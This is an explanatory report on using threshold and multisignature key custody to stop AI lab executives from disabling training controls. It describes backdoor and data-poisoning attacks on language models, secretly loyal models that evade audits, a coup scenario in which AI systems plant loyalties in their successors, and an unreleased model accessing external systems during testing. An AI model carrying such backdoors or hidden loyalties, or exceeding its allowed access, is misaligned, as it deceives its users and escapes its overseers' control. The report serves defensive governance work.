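# Multi-party key custody as a check on AI lab executives who could disable training controls

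## Why one executive can switch off an AI lab's training controls

Multi-party key custody divides the power to authorise an important action among several people. Each holds a cryptographic key, or a share of one, and a computer acts only once enough of them have signed. Cryptocurrency firms protect money this way, and the organisation that manages the top of the internet's naming system uses a version of the same method to protect its most important key. An AI lab could do the same for model training, so that nobody, including the chief executive, could change how a model learns without other people's agreement.

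### How a lab trains a model

A large AI model learns its behaviour from examples, rather than following explicit instructions written by programmers as ordinary software does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes such a model as layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and it repeats this over vast quantities of data. The result is a very long list of numbers. Nobody can check it by reading it, as they could a program, because researchers still understand little about how the numbers produce a given answer.

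Labs train AI models in stages, and developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training gives the model general knowledge and fluency from a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, with example answers that the lab has chosen and with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards some outputs over others. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which the lab may train further, test or release.

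A training control is a rule or check on how a lab trains its models. One control might require a second person to review new training data. Another might stop anyone from changing the reward settings, or the written specification of how the model should behave, outside a set procedure. Some controls exist to catch honest mistakes, and others to stop deliberate attacks. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides deliberate attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. A backdoor, a simple form of subversion, is harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase.

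A small amount of bad data can be enough to compromise an AI model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used just 250 malicious documents to install a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents contain about 287,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Banerjee and Aarne then consider a far larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker must plant about 287 million tokens for 287,000 to get through, which is still only 0.0003% of the data. Anyone who can turn the filter off needs to plant only 287,000. The exact figures are unreliable because they assume that the 250-document result holds at a scale well beyond the experiment. The thousandfold difference between the two attackers doesn't depend on that assumption, because it follows from the filter's removal rate.

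### Secret loyalties

The most serious form of subversion is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term for a model that advances the interests of a specific actor, its "principal", without disclosure to the people who operate, audit or use it. The principal could be a foreign state or an executive at the AI company itself. Customers, journalists and regulators can object to an open loyalty, such as an instruction in a published specification, but they can't object to a loyalty they don't know about.

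Real cases of secret loyalty are hard to identify. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to information the model had about who made it. If that is right, the episode doesn't count as a secret loyalty, because somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose to meet the definition in *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026), Kwon and colleagues' summary of their paper. It still gives an idea of what a secret loyalty might look like from outside.

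The best experimental evidence comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Lamerton and Roger trained open models of three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. Otherwise, the models were to behave as normal assistants. The trained models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 1% of matching conversations about a different politician.

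Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty using only prompts. Detection was 0% when the auditor did not know whom the model served, even if the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest detection rate for any technique on any model was 17%. Checking the training data worked better. A second AI model rated samples of the data and identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total, although its precision fell as their share shrank. The models were small and the loyalty was narrow, and 3% is far more poisoned data than the 250 documents in the Anthropic experiment. Still, the result favours controls on training data over tests of the trained model, which makes disabling those controls more valuable to an attacker.

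### What sets executives apart

Security measures usually limit what a person may do and alert someone more senior when that person exceeds those limits. This works poorly when there is nobody more senior. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, but among insiders they single out executives for particular scrutiny. Senior leaders often have authority to override security controls. They can present unusual access as a business need, while the same request from a junior engineer would raise questions. They may also influence the internal reviews meant to catch problems, for example by choosing the reviewers or setting the deadline.

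Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. None of these is a clear case of one leader defeating a technical control alone, so they support the general worry about unaccountable power more than the specific claim that one executive could switch off training controls. Banerjee and Aarne also caution that junior researchers and engineers handle training data and weights directly and attract less attention than an executive does. Any scheme therefore has to restrain them as well as the chief executive.

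In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties. In their scenario, a chief executive who has replaced most employees with obedient AI systems tells those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually loyal models reach the government and the armed forces. In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because it required a lot of technical work and basic deceptions were easy to discover, but they argued that automation would change that.

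*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that AI agents write over 90% of Anthropic's merged code. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Chief scientists, safety committees, chief executives and other people still make decisions such as whether to approve a costly pre-training run. Much of the hands-on work has therefore moved to machines, while the authority to direct it has stayed near the top. As a result, fewer colleagues would have to take part in a secret training job, and fewer would see it by accident, though this does not prove that a chief executive could run one today.

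In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires unwanted goals by accident. Someone who wants a loyal model will probably have to ask an AI research agent to build it, in something close to plain language, so a lab can look for such requests in what its staff type. The list of plausible principals is also short, with perhaps 25 high-priority names, and testers can try each one. But Banerjee also notes that senior executives can bypass security and monitoring requirements. Monitoring chat logs therefore deters a chief executive only if someone else controls the monitoring.

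An executive may also want to disable a control without any malicious intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, and a slow data review is an obvious control for an executive to waive two weeks before a launch. This may well be more common than malice. A scheme that several people must operate therefore has to withstand an impatient leader with a plausible reason, as well as a malicious leader who invents one.

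Forethought's research on secret loyalties recommends security that is "robust against senior executives", and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that developers allow no automatic trust over the training pipeline, "including for executives". Shared signing power is one way to try to provide this protection.

### Keys, quorums and gates

A tennis club might tell its bank to pay a cheque only if two of its three officers (the chair, treasurer and secretary) have signed it. Each officer is a key holder, and the quorum is the number who must act together, in this case 2 of 3. The gate is the clerk who checks the signatures against the club's instructions and refuses a cheque that has too few. An override is an authorised way round the normal rule, such as an instruction that lets the chair alone pay for urgent repairs.

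A bypass is a way to get the money out without the required signatures. The chair could persuade the bank to change the instructions, take cash from the bar till, or move the club's income to a new account that needs only one signature. Similarly, a lab executive could edit the software that checks signatures, train on machines that never check them, or build a new system without the check.

Digital signatures replace the ink. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for them, each signer has a pair of keys, which are in practice very large numbers. The private key stays secret. The public key, which corresponds to it, may go to anyone. Signing takes two steps:

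1. The signer's computer reduces the file to a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its entire contents.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.

The gate checks the signature by calculating the file's hash itself and testing the signature against that hash with the public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes. If anyone changes the file after it is signed, the hash will almost certainly change, as NIST explains in its standard for hash functions, and the check will fail. Several people can each sign separately, or use a mathematical method to make one signature together.

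Key holders need to sign something that doesn't change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints, because an attacker could otherwise train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap its weights for the legitimate ones. Checking integrity during training is much harder, they note, because the weights change constantly and so have no fixed hash to compare. This leaves two natural points at which to require signatures. The first is the start of a job, when the lab can list the code, data, starting checkpoint, settings and compute limit in a single file, the job manifest. The second is when the lab accepts a finished checkpoint. Banerjee's later essay suggests that signatures are needed every time a lab accepts a checkpoint, because labs keep training their models after release and each update is another chance to insert a loyalty.

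Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer and rest on different mathematics, so a lab setting up signing keys today has good reason to use those standards.

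### Three premises

Requiring several people's signatures can stop any single executive from turning off a lab's training controls only if all three of these premises hold. People outside AI have already had trouble with each of them.

1. **The protected act needs a signature.** A gate on large training jobs does nothing about a harmful change that fits into a small one. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, have kept a master key under heavy guard while the system that issued everyday certificates lay exposed.
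2. **No executive can produce the signature alone.** Seven keys are no protection if one person controls four of them in a 4 of 7 scheme, or can trick or frighten the other holders into signing. Ronin and Multichain, two cryptocurrency systems, had quorums that one party controlled. Key holders at the exchange Bybit approved a transaction that they could not read, and others have faced court orders and physical threats.
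3. **No executive can remove the need for the signature.** A leader might use an override, rewrite the gate or replace the people who hold the keys. The internet's root key has a fallback that staff can operate by themselves, and the pressure on OpenAI's board in November 2023 bears on what happens when the overseers themselves are replaceable.

The last premise looks the weakest for a company, because the people who maintain the gate usually work for the person it is meant to restrain. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it proposes. It expects that no single leader could remove some of them, such as government oversight, and that others would be harder to remove once a lab has implemented them efficiently and argued for them well.

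Even a scheme that satisfies all three premises can let a harmful file through. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* (2017), a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed person signed the file and that nobody altered it afterwards. It does not show that the file is wise or harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe a poisoning method, Phantom Transfer, that defeated an AI reviewer even when the reviewer was told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce. Seven honest key holders could study a dataset poisoned this way, find nothing wrong and sign it. Their signatures would later help an investigator see who had approved the dataset, but they would not protect the model.

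## How several people can share one signing key

The tennis club's bank could count the signatures on each cheque. Or the club could keep a single rubber stamp in a box that opens only with two officers' keys, and the bank would look only for the stamp. An AI lab can build digital versions of both arrangements. It can also build a third, which has no everyday equivalent, in which two officers produce the stamp's mark together, even though the whole stamp never exists anywhere. This third arrangement depends on dividing a number among several people.

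### Dividing a number

The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised a way to share a private key, called Shamir's secret sharing, that relies on a fact from school geometry that it takes at least two points to fix a straight line. His method avoids two problems with cutting the key's digits into pieces, which are that each piece makes the rest easier to guess and that losing one piece loses the key.

Suppose that any two of three holders should be able to recover the secret number 7. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts, so 22 becomes 5. A dealer, the person or computer that makes the shares, picks a random slope, here 5, and gets the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Each holder receives its value somewhere else:

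- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 12.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 17, which becomes 0.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 22, which becomes 5.

Holders 1 and 3 can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results modulo 17. The weights depend only on which holders take part. Holder 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1), or 3/2, and holder 3's is 1/(1 − 3), or −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 means multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which reduces to 1. The weights are therefore 27, which reduces to 10, and −9, which reduces to 8. The sum is 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which reduces to the secret, 7.

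A holder with only one share learns nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the secret plus the slope equals 12. If the secret is 0, the slope is 12; if the secret is 1, the slope is 11, and so on through all 17 possibilities. The dealer picked the slope at random, so all 17 are equally likely, and a faster computer would not help holder 1 narrow them down.

Larger quorums use curves. Three points fix a parabola, so a 3 of 5 scheme uses one, and a quorum of t uses a polynomial of degree t − 1. Real schemes also replace 17 with a much larger prime, which has 76 digits for Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm. To enforce a rule such as "two directors and one outsider", the dealer can write the key as the sum of two random numbers, split one of them among the directors so that any two can recover it, and give the other to every outsider.

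Splitting a key into shares protects it in storage, but signing can expose it. If the holders all type their shares into one computer, which rebuilds the key and signs, anyone who controls that computer can keep a copy of the key. That person can then sign alone for as long as the gate trusts the key, and the signatures will look genuine.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

A threshold scheme avoids this weak point. As NIST (2025) describes it, the parties jointly perform a cryptographic operation, such as signing, while the private key stays divided among them. Schnorr signatures suit this well because they are simple.

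A Schnorr signature starts from a fixed point G on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a number is easy. The security of the scheme depends on nobody being able to work backwards from the result to the number, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. If the private key is s, the public key is P = s·G. To sign a file, the signer takes three steps:

1. Pick a random number r, called a nonce, for this signature only, and calculate R = r·G.
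2. Hash R, P and the file together to get a number c, called the challenge.
3. Calculate z = r + c·s.

The signature is the pair (R, z). The gate computes c itself and checks that z·G = R + c·P, which is true whenever the signer knew s. Nobody can extract the key s from z without knowing the nonce r.

Step 3 and Shamir's recovery formula both use only addition and multiplication, so the holders can do the recovery as part of computing the signature. Each holder i in the quorum picks a nonce rᵢ and sends zᵢ = rᵢ + c·λᵢ·sᵢ, where sᵢ is the holder's share and λᵢ is its weight. These answers add up to the sum of the nonces plus c times the key, which is a valid z.

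Suppose holders 1 and 3 pick the nonces 4 and 9, and the challenge is 2. Holder 1 sends 4 + 2 × 10 × 12 = 244, which is 6 modulo 17. Holder 3 sends 9 + 2 × 8 × 5 = 89, which is 4. The total is 10. A single signer with the key 7 and the nonce 13 would get 13 + 2 × 7 = 27, which is also 10, so the two holders produced the same result without either of them ever having the key.

### FROST step by step

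In this simple version, a dishonest holder can open many signing sessions at once, wait to see the others' nonce points, choose matching ones, and combine the honest holders' answers into a signature on a file that they never approved. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591), by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies a protocol that prevents this. RFC 9591 is an informational document from the Internet Research Task Force, so it is not an official internet standard.

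In FROST, a coordinator who has no secret information passes messages between the holders:

1. Each holder picks two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the points Dᵢ = dᵢ·G and Eᵢ = eᵢ·G.
2. The coordinator sends everyone in the quorum the file and the full list of points.
3. Each holder confirms that the list includes their own points, and decides whether to approve the file.
4. Each holder calculates a binding factor ρᵢ for every member of the quorum, by hashing the group's public key, the file, the list of points and that member's number.
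5. Each holder adds up Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ for the whole quorum to get R, and hashes R, the public key and the file to get c.
6. Each holder sends zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + c·λᵢ·sᵢ, and deletes both nonces.
7. The coordinator adds the answers together and checks the finished signature.

FROST replaces the single nonce rᵢ with dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ. The binding factor ρᵢ depends on the file and on everybody's points, so changing any of them changes every holder's effective nonce. A holder's answer for one file and one set of signers is therefore useless in another session. As long as the lab generated and distributed the shares securely, FROST prevents forgery even if the coordinator and all but one of the holders needed for a quorum are dishonest. In a 4 of 7 scheme, that means the coordinator and any three holders.

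If a holder uses a nonce twice, anyone who sees both answers can work out that holder's share. Suppose holder 1 uses the nonce 4 again when the challenge is 5. The new answer is 4 + 5 × 10 × 12 = 604, which becomes 9, and the earlier answer was 6. The answers differ by 3 and so do the challenges, so 10 times the share must equal 1, and the share must be 12. A holder could reuse a nonce by accident if their software restarted from a backup made between the two rounds. Many single-signer systems guard against bad random numbers by calculating the nonce from the key and the file, but Connolly and colleagues warn that this lets an attacker recover the key when several people sign together.

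One uncooperative holder can also stall a session. The coordinator can identify a bad answer by testing it against that holder's public value, then try again with someone else. FROST has no equivalent test for holders who don't respond, but another protocol, ROAST, can run on top of it and work around them.

The holders still have to decide for themselves whether to sign the file. Connolly and colleagues recommend that applications check their inputs so that holders do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". A job manifest is short enough to read, but a checkpoint can run to terabytes, so the holders would sign its hash. Each holder would need an independent way to confirm that the hash belongs to the right checkpoint.

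### Making the key and renewing the shares

If a dealer creates the shares, the holders must trust the dealer to use good random numbers, keep the key secret and delete it afterwards. The holders can check that their shares are consistent. In the example, the dealer would publish 7·G and 5·G, and holder 1 would confirm that 12·G is their sum. This check can't detect whether the dealer kept a copy of the key.

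Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder picks a random line and sends one value from it to each of the others, keeping one. Each then adds up the values they have. With three lines chosen to match the earlier example, again modulo 17, this gives:

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 1's line, 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| From holder 2's line, 10 + 7x | 0 | 7 | 14 |
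| From holder 3's line, 11 + 13x | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| Total, which is the holder's share | 12 | 0 | 5 |

The three lines add up to 7 + 5x, so the shares are the same as before, but nobody has chosen or seen the 7. Protocols for real use include the dealer check described above and also require each holder to prove that they know the number behind the point they publish. Otherwise, the last holder to publish could choose a point that cancels out everyone else's and control the key alone.

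Holders can renew their shares in the same way, using lines with a secret of 0. If the new lines add up to 4x, the shares rise by 4, 8 and 12, to become 16, 8 and 0. The combined line is now 7 + 9x, so the key is still 7 and the gate's public key stays the same. A thief who has holder 1's old share and holder 3's new one would calculate 10 × 12 + 8 × 0 = 120, which becomes 1 rather than the key, 7. Regular renewal therefore limits the time a thief has to collect a quorum.

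If holders 1 and 3 leave the lab and keep their old shares, they can still sign together after a renewal, because those shares still produce 7 and the gate still trusts the same public key. The lab can shut them out only by changing the public key. A quorum can also use a similar procedure, without the other holders' agreement, to issue shares to an entirely different group of people under a different quorum. Nobody watching the gate would notice. This is a serious drawback in a scheme meant to stop an executive from quietly replacing awkward key holders.

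### Three constructions compared

A threshold signature is one of three main ways for a lab to require a quorum. Another is a multisignature, in which each holder makes and keeps their own complete key. The gate has a list of the public keys and the approval rule, and it counts valid signatures from different people. There is no dealer, and the rule can be anything a programmer can write down, such as "two directors and one outsider".

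The remaining option is to keep the whole key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. The device signs only after a quorum of holders have inserted their smart cards. The internet's root key has a quorum of 3 out of 7 holders. The cards usually unlock the device but contain no part of the signing key, so the device's firmware enforces the quorum, and a malicious or faulty update could ignore it. Anyone who can restore a backup of the key onto another device may be able to set a new quorum rule, and whoever runs the attached computer may be able to get an extra file signed while the device is unlocked.

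| | Multisignature | Threshold signature | HSM with a card quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a complete signing key exists | With each holder, but none is enough alone | Nowhere, unless a dealer or a quorum builds it | In the HSM and its backups |
| Who must be trusted, besides whoever controls the gate's settings | Nobody else in particular | The dealer, if there is one, and the authors of the signing software | The firmware vendor, the backup holders and the operator of the attached computer |
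| Whether the signature identifies the signers | Yes | No | No, though a separate log may list the cards |
| What changes at the gate when a holder is replaced | The list of public keys | Possibly nothing | Possibly nothing |
| Post-quantum version | Available with existing standards | Still at the proposal stage | Available with existing standards, if the device supports them |

The protection from both multisignatures and threshold signatures depends on who can change the gate's settings. In a multisignature, the gate's software enforces the quorum, so an executive who controlled that software could change "4 of 7" to "1 of 7". Threshold signatures enforce the quorum mathematically, but the same executive could just as easily replace the group's public key with a personal one.

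A threshold signature is worth the added complexity when the group can't change the system that checks its signatures, such as a payment network that accepts only one ordinary signature, or when the group wants to hide who signed. An AI lab writes its own checking system and has good reason to want the signers' names, so a multisignature looks like the better default, with each holder's key in a separate small hardware device so nobody can copy it from a laptop.

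### Knowing who signed

An ordinary threshold signature looks the same whichever quorum made it. The coordinator's records may help an investigator, because FROST assumes that messages carry proof of who sent them if the group wants to identify holders who misbehave. The mathematical part of that evidence fails when a whole quorum colludes. Holders 1 and 3 can together work out the full line, and with it holder 2's share, and then produce answers in holder 2's name that pass every check on the share. To prevent this, the lab would need each holder to sign their messages with a personal key as well, which would add a multisignature alongside the threshold signature.

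Accountable threshold signatures identify the signers without a separate log. In one design, each holder has an independent key, and the signers combine their signatures into a single short one, sent with a list of who signed. The gate combines the listed signers' public keys and checks the signature against the combined key. The other holders can't frame someone who didn't sign, even if they all collude.

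Other designs hide the list from the public but give a designated tracer a secret key that can recover it. This could suit a lab that wants outsiders to verify its approvals without learning which employees gave them. The lab would have to decide who keeps the tracing key. A chief executive would be a poor choice, because a list of the four people who signed also identifies the three who did not, and an executive could use it to find out whom to pressure.

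### When every holder is needed

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of academic cryptographers, ran into the drawback of requiring every key holder to participate. It held an online vote from 17 October to 16 November to elect three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three parts were required, so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or decide the outcome.

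One trustee then lost their part of the key. In an announcement that Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*, IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said nobody could now obtain the result. It restarted the vote on 21 November. According to NDTV, the trustee resigned, and IACR changed its rule so that two of the three keys would be enough.

A quorum of t out of n survives the loss of n − t keys and resists t − 1 dishonest holders, so for a given n, lowering t protects against lost keys but makes collusion easier. If each trustee had an independent 5% chance of losing a key, a 3 of 3 election would fail about 14% of the time and a 2 of 3 election less than 1% of the time. But the 2 of 3 election would let two dishonest trustees read the votes, instead of requiring all three.

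The loss was final for the society because the votes were already encrypted. A lab whose signers lose their keys can recover by installing new public keys in the gate. But anyone who can install keys can also take over the gate. An executive who wanted friendlier signers could wait for someone to lose a key, or arrange for it to happen. A lab therefore needs a quorum that tolerates some losses, mainly so that it rarely has to replace keys in an emergency.

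A delay can make it safer to replace a key holder. Swambo's doctoral thesis, *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2022), proposes a system that holds each withdrawal for a set period, during which the owner or an automated server can reject it. Swambo argues that this balances security and access in a way that standard multisignature custody does not. A lab could delay the replacement of a key holder in the same way, notifying every existing holder and giving each of them time to object.

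### Choosing an algorithm and planning to replace it

FROST's security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which a large enough quantum computer could solve. Connolly and colleagues state that FROST does not aim to provide post-quantum security. NIST's post-quantum standards include the signature algorithm ML-DSA, which relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

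Dividing an ML-DSA key among several people is much harder than dividing a Schnorr key. ML-DSA needs its secret numbers to stay small, but Shamir's weights can be large. In the example, the weight 8 would turn a share of 1 into 8, about as far from 0 as a number can get modulo 17. An ML-DSA signer must also discard any attempt that would leak information about the key, then start again. A group has to make that decision jointly, without leaking information through the discarded attempts.

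PQShield, a company that takes part in NIST's threshold project, lists two proposed solutions in its notice *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*. Mithril is a threshold version of ML-DSA that uses shares designed to be short, and Hermine is a threshold scheme in the style of Raccoon, another lattice signature.

NIST's project is still at an early stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) set out the final call for submissions in January. Teams preview their plans, then submit full packages for public analysis. *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026) reports 26 write-ups from 23 teams in the first round of previews, and NIST scheduled 24 more talks for the third round, in September and October. NIST aims to collect reference material, so a successful submission will not automatically become a standard. A lab that wants a standardised post-quantum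 quorum today can ask each holder for an ordinary ML-DSA signature. Each signature takes up a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside a checkpoint.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December strengthen the case for doing so, because the affected algorithms were not named and could include the elliptic-curve signatures that FROST produces. US security agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to migrate their own systems several years earlier than before, by the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Keys that authorise the training of a leading model surely belong in the critical group.

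The post-quantum standards may not last forever either. In November, Anthropic shared separate results about lattices, including a new quantum attack on the kind that ML-DSA uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-DSA, which is impossible in practice. But CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, expects the attack to improve. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported a much more damaging attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used.

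CIRG advises organisations to continue moving to the post-quantum standards, to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine schemes based on different mathematics, and to make each scheme easy to replace. For a gate, combining schemes means every holder signs twice, for example with ML-DSA and with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hash functions. The gate must require both signatures, because if it accepted either one, an attacker would need to break only the weaker scheme.

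Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a mistake made in a rushed change is more dangerous than the new attack. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the National Security Agency wants faster migration away from older algorithms, but it also stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength.

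When an AI lab replaces its signing algorithm, it must replace every public key that the gate trusts, which is also what an executive would need to do to seize control of the gate. News that the algorithm was broken would give an executive a good excuse to do this over a weekend. The lab can prepare by registering a reserve public key for each holder when it first sets up the gate, using a different algorithm. If the main algorithm fails, the same people switch to their reserve keys, and nobody needs emergency authority to choose new ones. The holders should also re-sign any checkpoints still in use before the old algorithm becomes breakable, because after that a forger could create a signature and backdate it.

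## Two-person approval at AI labs today

AI labs already require a second person's approval for some sensitive actions, mostly to prevent theft of model weights. Rules designed to prevent theft leave much of the training process uncovered, and they restrain an executive less well than a thief because the executive may have the authority to order the action.

### What the labs have published

In 2023 Anthropic described the basic arrangement, which it called multi-party authorisation. Under it, nobody has standing access to the most important systems, and anyone who needs access must give a business reason and ask a coworker to grant it for a limited time. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards for models that might help people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic said these included more than 100 security controls, among them two-party authorisation for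 access to model weights, stricter procedures for changing software, and a list of approved programs that staff computers may run.

These controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's policy at the time did not require ASL-3 security to withstand "sophisticated insiders," which it defined as insiders who had persistent access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Many senior technical leaders would fit that definition. Under the same policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate.

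A two-person rule also lets the requester choose whom to ask, unless the lab assigns the approver. Suppose 20 colleagues can approve a request, and each has an independent 5% chance of agreeing to an improper one that comes with a plausible reason. The chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An executive couldn't ask all 20 without attracting attention, but would probably have a good idea of whom to ask first.

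OpenAI published similar rules in 2024, when it described how it secures its research computers. More than one person must approve access to model weights, and the same rule applies to merging code into the version that runs its infrastructure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for releases. The company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, so the group can't block a release that leadership wants. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions.

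Rules for training came later. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to have structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a leading model.

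OpenAI recommends that several senior managers review that documentation and that each be able to veto the job. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as examples. OpenAI also recommends that training pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. It has started to implement the recommendations and expects to revise them.

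This looks like the closest a lab has come in public to a quorum for training. If every reviewer really can stop a job, an executive has to persuade all of them. But a veto is weaker than a required signature, because the job can go ahead if a reviewer is on holiday or never hears about it. The reviewers in these examples also all work for the company's management. The automatic pause is better in one respect, because the job stops if nobody responds. An executive could still defeat it by lengthening the time limit or downgrading the alert, so those settings need as much protection as the job itself.

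Google has described a technical control in more detail than the other labs have, although it built the control for software in general. Binary Authorization for Borg, named after the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, checks that a job's code came from an approved build process and that a second person reviewed it. It can block a job that fails. Engineers can bypass it in an emergency with an override called breakglass, but using the override alerts other staff and leaves a record for them to audit. It is unclear from Google's description whether training jobs for its Gemini models go through the same checks.

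Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, is less specific. It ties the security of weights to a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, and it has a corporate governance body decide whether a model is safe enough to release. xAI made its clearest public commitment to a second reviewer only after changes to Grok had twice gone out without proper review.

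### How changes to Grok escaped review

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt, the written instructions given to the model before each conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction.

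On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, circumventing the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

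xAI did not name the person or explain how they got around the review. Musk had posted about the same subject, so some commentators suspected an order from the top, but no public evidence shows who made or requested the change. How it happened matters more for the design of a gate. A reviewer may have approved the change without reading it, or an administrator may have had the power to skip the review. It is also possible that the review was only a custom, with no software to enforce it. Each of these faults needs a different repair.

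The checks xAI had promised covered Grok's prompt, but other changes can also alter its behaviour. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the Grok account on X. It said the update was separate from the language model and had been active for 16 hours. Either nobody had reviewed the update properly or the reviewers had missed what it would do.

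Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions came to light the same week. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced them by asking Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt and suspected that the model had inferred whose views to consult from Musk's ownership of xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the prompt to discourage the behaviour.

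Anyone could see the searches, so there is little doubt they happened. The explanation for them is still an inference, because outsiders have not examined the training data and reward settings that could confirm it or rule it out. An investigator with signed job manifests for Grok 4 would have known what xAI trained it on and who had approved that.

Users also caught the prompt changes quickly, because a new prompt takes effect at once and people can often get the model to repeat it. A change to training data is much harder for outsiders to spot, as Lamerton and Roger's experiment with a hidden loyalty showed. If a lab can't reliably enforce review of a few paragraphs of instructions, it has little reason to trust the same process with a training run.

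### The SL5 draft standard

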